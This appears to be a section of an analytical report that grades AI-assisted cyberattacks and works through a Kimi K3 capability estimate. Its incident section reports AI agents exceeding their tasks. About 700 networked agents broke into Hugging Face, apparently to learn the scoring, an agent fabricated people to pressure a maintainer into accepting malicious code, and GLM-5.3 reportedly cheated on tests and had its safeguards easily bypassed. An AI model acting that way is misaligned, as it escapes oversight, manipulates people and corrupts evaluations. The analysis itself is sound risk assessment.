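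## Checking the estimate against real attacks and incidents

Real attacks are a more valid test of operational capability than cyber ranges because they include most of what tests leave out, such as live defenders, targets that nobody prepared for a test and attackers who risk arrest. They are also much less precise, because investigators usually have to infer how many people took part, how much they spent and what their AI model did.

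### How to grade an observed attack

To grade an attack, an analyst needs to know what the attackers achieved and how strong the target's defenses were. These facts show how hard the job was, so the analyst can estimate what kind of team would have been needed to do it with the tools of 2024. That estimate grades the operation on a fixed baseline. The analyst also needs to know how many people took part, how long they worked and what resources they already had, to assess what the attackers actually put in.

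Suppose one person spends three weeks and $4,000 stealing files from a bank's hardened network, and the same theft would have taken a ten-person team months in 2024. The result matches an OC3 operation but the resources match OC2, so the case is evidence of uplift. If an intelligence agency with a hundred available staff had stolen the same files, the case would show no such uplift, because the agency could have done it without AI. AI would at most have saved it time and money.

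Attackers often operate below their own level, so identifying the attacker doesn't settle the grade of the attack.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

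If human labor was the group's bottleneck, leaving only 10 to 20% of the work to people would let the same staff attack five to ten times as many targets. This claim about cost and volume is the strongest one about attacker levels that the campaign supports.

Even that multiple may be too high. The percentage covers only tactical work, so it leaves out building the software that directed Claude. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, and couldn't directly see work that people did without Claude. Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that people had to check such claims, which slowed the campaign.

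Anthropic calls the group well-resourced but gives no headcount or budget, and it doesn't describe the targets' defenses in detail. The attackers mostly used open-source tools and did little advanced exploit development, which looks more like OC2 or OC3 than the OC4 that the label "state-sponsored" suggests. But the group seems to have handed its access to other teams after the break-ins, which suggests that a larger organization was behind it. The group may therefore be at OC4 even though its technical work here appears closer to OC2 or OC3.

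The campaign is weak evidence of what an OC2 attacker could do with the same model. Even if Claude did 90% of the tactical work, someone still had to build the surrounding software, pick valuable targets and recognize false results. A lone professional might be unable to do one of these, which would be enough to stop the operation. There is also no comparison with a similar campaign without AI, so we can't tell whether the group would have broken into the same organizations anyway.

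Anthropic argues that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks like this, partly because the tools were ordinary. That prediction is reasonable, but this campaign didn't test it.

### A less skilled attacker in 2026

A campaign against FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks, is better evidence about weak attackers. Amazon's security team investigated the campaign, and CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that the attacker was a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical skill and no link to state-sponsored groups. The attacker used commercial AI tools to help compromise more than 600 devices in 55 countries. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) adds that the attacker used no zero-days and had limited success against hardened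 systems.

The table grades both campaigns. The last three rows are rough judgments, because no investigator has published an OC grade for either.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Firewall campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Access to more than 600 devices |
| Defenses | Not reported | Weak where the attacker succeeded |
| People | Not reported | One person or a small group |
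| Time | Not reported | January 11 to February 18 |
| Prior resources | Considerable, including custom software | No state resources; otherwise not reported |
| Grade of the operation | OC2 or OC3, by technical work | OC1 or OC2 |
| Attacker's own level | Possibly OC4 | OC1 by skill, OC2 by time |
| Claim supported | Cost and volume | Cost and volume, and perhaps uplift from OC1 to OC2 |

The firewall attacker averaged about 15 devices a day for more than five weeks, which would be hard for an amateur working by hand. But 600 easy break-ins don't show that the attacker could manage a hard one, and RAND places untargeted attacks at OC1 or OC2 regardless of the number of victims. Conventional software can also automate attacks on weak passwords, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the scale. The case is modest evidence that AI can help someone with an amateur's skill run a campaign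 as large as a professional's. The campaign took place before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so attackers with newer models may have less trouble with hardened systems than this one did.

Anthropic has since made a stronger claim. According to CyberScoop, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including exploit production by a group of Chinese undergraduates and a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations. If the conclusion is right, hacking skill no longer separates OC2 from OC4, although staff, money and legal cover still do.

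A news story carried by WDBO, a US broadcaster, quotes Anthropic as saying that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. These cases can show that an attack is possible, but not how often a lone attacker manages it. Even Anthropic's broader sample of 832 banned accounts includes only users the company caught.

### AI agents without a human attacker

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these models got in by basic means. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.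 The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

This incident is relevant to replacement claims because no criminal was directing the agents. It shows that AI agents can break into a real organization, which tests on simulated networks can't show. But headcount is a poor measure of the attack's level. An attack by 700 people would exceed OC4's ceiling of 100, but copies of the same model probably share many blind spots and lack the range of experience of 700 people. OpenAI also supplied the models and computing power, which a criminal would have to pay for. The break-in doesn't show that the agents could have sustained themselves or stayed hidden for months, so it falls well short of showing that AI alone can run an OC3 operation.

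Most of the attacks in AISI's July tests failed. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but judged that several attempts nearly succeeded.

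The case adds something that few test scores measure, because an agent tried a human route into a target without anyone telling it to.

The 21% and 3% rates measure how often agents went beyond their task, not how well they could attack. A model that never went beyond its task might be just as capable, and a criminal would tell it to attack. The developers' safeguards were also off, as is usual in such tests, so the rates don't describe what an ordinary customer would see.

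### Government reports from autumn 2026

Individual cases can't show whether AI is changing attacks in general. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that AI made attackers faster and more persistent, let them work at larger scale and cut their costs. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

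Most of what the NCSC calls "an uplift in capability" is lower cost and higher volume. To support a claim of uplift, the agency would also have to show that some of these attackers previously couldn't carry out such attacks at all.

Attackers are using ready-made software that directs AI agents, often with cheap open-weight models. This makes Anthropic's 2025 prediction more plausible, because a weaker group no longer has to build that software. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these programs, so finding it in an attack doesn't indicate the attacker's capability level.

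The timing of the rise is also uncertain. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both findings could be true if attackers had begun using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC may also have received better evidence in the meantime. Without published counts, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

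Japan's published counts of unauthorized access to personal data rose sharply. Companies reported 830 cases in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, or about 10 a day. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the Japanese website Nippon.com, reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but doesn't say how many.

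A fivefold rise in reports can come from a smaller rise in attacks, because one attack on a cloud service can affect many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a single attack in November that affected about 2,200 companies. If each had filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the government received between April 1 and October 16. Companies must report a breach within days of discovering it, so the October figures partly reflect when companies noticed attacks that may have started earlier.

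The same article cites a private survey of breaches at the service providers themselves, which rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. This makes it more likely that successful attacks increased, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. At most, the Japanese figures support a claim about cost and volume. The number of people affected doesn't help grade attacker capability either, since a huge database may have weak protection.

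### Attacks that investigators miss or misjudge

The best evidence of how attackers use AI comes from developers' logs, but each developer's logs cover only its own models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that combined OpenAI's models with Claude. Neither company's logs alone would have shown all of the attackers' AI use. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has logs of its use.

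*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, predicts that visibility will worsen as attackers move to open-weight models. Developers also choose what to publish and have commercial reasons to be selective. Investigators without logs can look for signs of AI use, such as inhumanly fast activity, but attackers can hide or fake them.

The essay also cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If that share rose to 20%, reports would increase by a third without any additional crime. Greater public concern about AI could cause such a rise, although it would matter less in Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data.

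The NCSC finds that attacks with the new AI software are noisy and easy to detect, which fits AI agents' weak results in evasion tests. But investigators are most likely to miss quiet attacks, so the attacks they study would look noisy even if some attackers had learned to hide.

A mistaken attribution can make a case seem like stronger or weaker evidence of uplift than it is. If the 2025 espionage group was actually a few criminals without state support, the campaign would be much stronger evidence of uplift. The firewall campaign would be weaker evidence if the attacker was more skilled than Amazon believed. An analyst should check whether the level statement would still hold if the attribution were wrong.

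None of these cases clearly shows a lone attacker doing the work of an OC3 team. How much that absence means depends on what share of such attacks investigators would recognize. Suppose they would recognize one in ten, which requires detecting the attack and correctly identifying both the attacker and the role of AI. If five such attacks had happened, there would be a 59% chance that investigators had recognized none. With 20 attacks, the chance would fall to 12%. The public record is therefore reasonable evidence that such attacks aren't yet common, but weak evidence that nobody can carry one out.

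## A complete mapping, worked from test results to a level statement

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good model for a complete worked example. Anyone can download its weights, and UK AISI and CAISI published its results and most of the test conditions in July 2026, then updated them on August 12. Suppose a security planner wants to know whether an OC2 attacker using K3 can run OC3 operations.

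On that evidence, the answer is mostly no. K3 gives a lone professional extra labor, which may be enough for the smallest operations that count as OC3, but it doesn't supply most of what separates one professional from a ten-person syndicate.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. On narrow tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in all four difficulty tiers, four months after Opus 4.6 was released. On cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

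DeepSeek V4-Pro's results were more uneven. It matched a five-month-old leading model on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been a leading cyber model even at release.

K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did better on both tests that UK AISI and CAISI gave it. The average ExploitBench score for the leading models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

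| Model | The Last Ones: average step | The Last Ones: runs completed | ExploitBench score | ExploitBench: flaws used to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 32 | None | 24% | Not compared here |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| Leading closed models, July 2026 | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 76% | 20 of 41 on average |

K3's average on The Last Ones is one step beyond that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. By that measure K3 trails by about five months, but this figure understates the gap in exploit writing. Mythos Preview, announced three months before K3, ran its own code on 21 of the 41 targets, while K3 did so on none.

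In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives Epoch AI's more recent estimate, a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which is a newer model than K3. Epoch AI uses a different index, so the longer lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are slowing down. Closed models also jumped ahead in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its own figure couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match that jump.

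### Defining the claim

The planner is asking about uplift, so they need to specify an attacker. Zhang recommends doing this before looking at the scores. In this example, the attacker is at the top of OC2: one broadly capable security professional with five weeks, $10,000, personal equipment and no existing access to the target.

The planner also has to say which part of OC3 the claim covers. With 2024 tools as the baseline, OC3 starts just above what one professional could do in several weeks, or about 200 hours of skilled work. It ends at what ten people could do in several months, or 4,800 to 9,600 hours. An attacker whose capability rises from the equivalent of 200 hours to 300 has entered OC3 but is still far from matching a syndicate.

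The target matters too. The Last Ones supports claims about small company networks with weak defenses. A hardened network needs a separate answer.

### Recording the test conditions

The table lists the conditions of K3's range test and how each would distort an estimate for this attacker.

| Condition | Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 32 steps across about 20 machines, or 20 hours of expert work | None, if the claim is limited to such networks |
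| Access at the start | Inside the network | Too high, unless the attacker can buy access |
| Defenders | None, no penalty for alarms, and a planted route | Too high |
| Tools and elicitation | Not described | Probably too low |
| Token budget | 100 million per attempt | Possibly too low |
| Attempts | 10 | Wide uncertainty in both directions |
| Success | All 32 steps | None |
| Safeguards | K3's own, which didn't stop it from attacking | None |

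One success in ten runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true success rate. The successful run also raises the average. If the ten runs averaged step 17 and one reached step 32, the other nine averaged about step 15, so a typical K3 run stops a little before the halfway point.

The range also takes only 20 hours of work, a tenth of what the attacker could do in five weeks. An OC2 professional could probably complete The Last Ones without AI, so even a perfect score would not show that K3 had raised this attacker to OC3. Any uplift has to come from the extra work K3 does across many runs.

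UK AISI and CAISI also place models on a common scale, where a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, so it provides little information about attacks on networks.

### Estimating labor and cost

The estimate needs seven assumptions, and most of them are weak.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A. The attacker's working time | 200 hours | Five 40-hour weeks |
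| B. Cost of one run of 100 million tokens | $100 | A guess; AISI's figures were $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2 |
| C. Other costs, including access to the target | $4,000 | A guess |
| D. Supervision | 1 hour per run | A guess |
| E. Skilled work in a typical run | 10 hours | About half of the 32 steps, if all steps take equal work |
| F. Share of that work that is useful on a real network | 50% | A guess, to discount for the test's limited validity |
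| G. How the work divides | Freely among runs | Optimistic |

Assumption E is probably too high, because the steps of a range aren't equal units of work and K3 stalls before the later ones. Assumption F isn't based on any measurement. It represents everything the range leaves out, such as defenders who shut the attacker out partway through a run.

After other costs, $6,000 is left, which buys 60 runs. Supervising them takes 60 of the attacker's 200 hours. The total amount of useful skilled work is:

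(200 − 60) + 60 × 10 × 0.5 = 440 hours

That is 2.2 times the attacker's labor without AI. By labor alone, the operation would fall just inside OC3, at 5% to 9% of that level's maximum labor.

The result depends most on F and G. Under the alternative to G, K3 starts each 20-hour job and the attacker finishes it. Each job then takes the attacker 16 hours (15 of work and one of supervision) instead of 20. In five weeks, the attacker can complete 12.5 jobs instead of 10, or 250 hours' worth of work. The table shows the results of changing either or both assumptions.

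| Useful share of K3's work | Work divides freely | Attacker must finish each job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440 hours: bottom of OC3 | 250 hours: barely inside OC3 |
| 10% | 200 hours: OC2, no gain | 200 hours: OC2, no gain |

At a useful share of 10%, each run does one hour of useful work and takes one hour to supervise, so K3 adds nothing. At 100%, the total would be 740 hours if the work could be divided freely, which is at most 15% of the labor at OC3's ceiling. These two assumptions therefore determine whether the attacker enters OC3, but no plausible change to them brings the attacker close to OC3's ceiling.

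Cost estimates also favor using K3 as an assistant. With a 10% success rate, the expected cost of one fully autonomous success on the range is $1,000, and the interval on the success rate stretches that from about $225 to $40,000. Ten attempts would also need ten hours of supervision to save 20 hours of work, so each hour saved costs $100. If the attacker instead takes over when a run stalls, one $100 run saves about ten hours for one hour of supervision, or roughly $11 per hour saved. (Both figures are for the range itself, before any discount.)

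### Who can run the model

K3 is easy to download but hard to run. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill ten AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so an attacker would need two servers, or 16 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting them continuously for five weeks would cost about $40,000, four times the OC2 budget.

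The $100 run in assumption B therefore depends on a hosting company that serves many customers from the same machines and could keep logs or cut the attacker off. With the $6,000 left for computing, the attacker could rent private servers for only about 125 hours. The license is a much smaller obstacle because it permits use and modification, its commercial conditions don't apply to internal use, and a criminal could ignore them anyway.

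### Filling in the component profile

Labor is only one of the eight components of an attacker's capability. The table compares the attacker using K3 with a full OC3 team.

| Component | OC2 attacker with Kimi K3 | OC3 team | Does K3 close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical labor | 200 to 440 hours | 4,800 to 9,600 hours | Slightly |
| Rare expertise | One professional, plus a model that built no complete exploits on ExploitBench | Ten experienced professionals | Not shown |
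| Money | $10,000 | $1 million | No |
| Infrastructure | Personal | Major | Only help with setup |
| Human sources | Convincing messages | Few, unless the attacker is an insider | Not tested |
| Physical access | None | None, unless the attacker is an insider | No |
| Legal cover | None | None | No gap |
| Patience | Several weeks | Several months | No, because the money runs out |

Expertise is the likely bottleneck against hardened targets. K3 failed all 41 ExploitBench tasks. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so K3 might still write an exploit occasionally, but an attacker who needs a new one for a particular browser can't rely on K3 to write it.

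The attacker may not need one against weakly defended companies. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy that already includes access brokers, who sell entry to networks, and marketplaces for cyber weapons. An attacker can therefore buy the foothold that the range supplied for free, and part of the $4,000 in assumption C is for this purchase. Saxe also argues that no single task limits most of this economy and that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once. If he is right, a profile based on one decisive bottleneck will underestimate the effect on ordinary crime. His argument is better support for more attacks at OC2 than for a move to OC3, because OC3's larger teams can buy from the same markets.

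### Comparing the estimate with outside evidence

Irregular's independent tests of K3 fit the estimate well. According to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, its set of long, multi-stage attacks, while GLM-5.2 had solved none. But K3 had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, which uses real products. Irregular attributes the remaining gap between K3 and closed models more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge.

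Despite the ExploitBench zero, K3 solved some browser exploitation challenges among Irregular's isolated tasks, so it has some ability to write exploits. That is a reason to describe the expertise gap as "not shown" to have closed rather than claim that K3 can't close it.

Records of real attacks are less useful here because they rarely identify the model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) interprets "Black October", a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in autumn 2026, as a sign that AI cyber risks are starting to materialize. But disclosures report flaws that people have found, not attacks by lone professionals, and K3 is a weak candidate for finding and exploiting such flaws. The surge therefore shouldn't raise or lower K3's estimate.

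The NCSC's autumn finding that AI-assisted attacks were cheaper, more persistent and mostly preventable is closer to what the estimate predicts. It is compatible with many OC2 attackers getting more done, although it isn't specific to K3 either.

### The level statement

With these results, the planner could write:

> Kimi K3 (open weights, released July 2026) can give an OC2 attacker (one capable professional with five weeks, $10,000 and no access to the target) more skilled labor. This estimate uses RAND's OC definitions and results published by August 12, 2026, and measures uplift against a baseline of 2024 tools. Against company networks of about 20 machines with weak defenses, the attacker's level with K3 ranges from OC2 to the bottom of OC3, and OC2 is the best single grade. Against hardened targets, the tests show no increase in level. The estimate covers technical labor, exploit writing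 and token costs, but not evasion, human sources, physical access or operations that last months. It assumes that the attacker can buy initial access and use a hosted copy of K3. Confidence is high that the attacker remains far below OC3's ceiling, but low about whether the attacker enters OC3 at all, because nobody has measured how much of K3's work would be useful on a real network.

Someone in a hurry might have written this instead:

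> Kimi K3 has reached OC3. It can take over a corporate network by itself for $100, and anyone can download it.

The short version is persuasive because it is built from facts, but it leaves out their qualifications. K3 took over a simulated corporate network by itself in only one run out of ten, and it started inside the network, which had no defenders. The assumed $100 covers one attempt, so a success would cost about $1,000. Anyone can download K3, but an OC2 attacker can't afford to host it privately for a whole operation.

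The phrase "has reached OC3" is the worst part because it could refer to replacement, uplift or cost. A company might conclude from it that SL2 no longer protects it from lone hackers. The test can't support that conclusion because the range had no active defenders or defensive tools.

A company can act on the longer version, which suggests that each skilled attacker will get more done against small, poorly protected networks and identifies the assumption that most needs testing. Its upper limit is still less trustworthy than its lower one, because a better agent program could reveal abilities in K3 that these tests missed. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

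### When to make a fresh estimate

The statement about K3 soon stopped describing the best open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on September 17, five weeks after the K3 update. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

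GLM-5.3's results weaken several parts of the K3 estimate. A Reuters story by Baptista and Chen gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 as 54.4%, compared with 32% for K3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model.

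It is also much easier to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters and that its weights are released under the permissive MIT license. At half a byte per parameter, it would fit on two of the chips in the earlier example. Renting those for five weeks would cost about $5,000, which an OC2 attacker could afford.

A new estimate for GLM-5.3 would still need a discount for validity, perhaps a larger one. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated instructions in separate tests, so an analyst should check how it succeeded at each task before converting its successes into hours.

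K3's successor is another reason to update. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot says rivals top US models on coding. This should make the model worse at hacking, but better coding could make it more useful to an attacker. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, so we don't know whether it raises or lowers the attacker level.

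Some results should also reopen the estimate for K3 itself:

- a better agent program or larger token budget that lets it finish The Last Ones regularly
- a complete exploit on ExploitBench, or a verified success against a real product
- a range test with active defenders, which would replace the guess in assumption F
- a large drop in the cost of hosting it
- a documented attack in which a lone professional used it to do a syndicate's work

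A rough threshold helps separate important results from minor ones. For 60 runs to bring the attacker's total to 4,800 hours, each would have to contribute about 78 hours of useful work, compared with 5 in the K3 estimate. A model that reaches step 20 instead of step 17 falls far short of that, but one that reliably completes week-long attacks would justify redoing the mapping.

Closed models' results give advance warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Zero Energy, the hardened range that two OpenAI models broke into, imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is much closer to an AI developer's network than The Last Ones is. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by the 4 to 7 months AISI reported, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's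 November result between March and June 2027. A planner whose defenses take a year to build should start from that forecast rather than from K3.

### Common errors

Six errors account for much of the difference between a careful translation and a careless one.

| Error | How it shows | What it would do to the K3 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading task tiers as attacker tiers | "It solves expert tasks, so it is an expert attacker" | Grade K3 by the difficulty of isolated problems, ignoring that most range runs stalled near the halfway point |
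| Treating hours as skill | A total in hours that doesn't say whose hours they are | Give an amateur the same 440 hours, although the figure assumes that a professional checks the work |
| Converting a best run into a typical one | "Can complete" with no number of attempts | Credit every run with 20 hours of work instead of 10, raising 440 hours to 740 |
| Averaging over a bottleneck | One combined score for abilities that an attack needs together | Let progress on the range hide the lack of complete exploits |
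| Ignoring who can obtain the model | "Anyone can run it", or a closed model's score with safeguards off applied to ordinary users | Overlook the $40,000 needed to host K3 privately for five weeks |
| Letting an estimate go stale | No date or model version, or "open-weight models can't do this" | Apply K3's limits to GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro |
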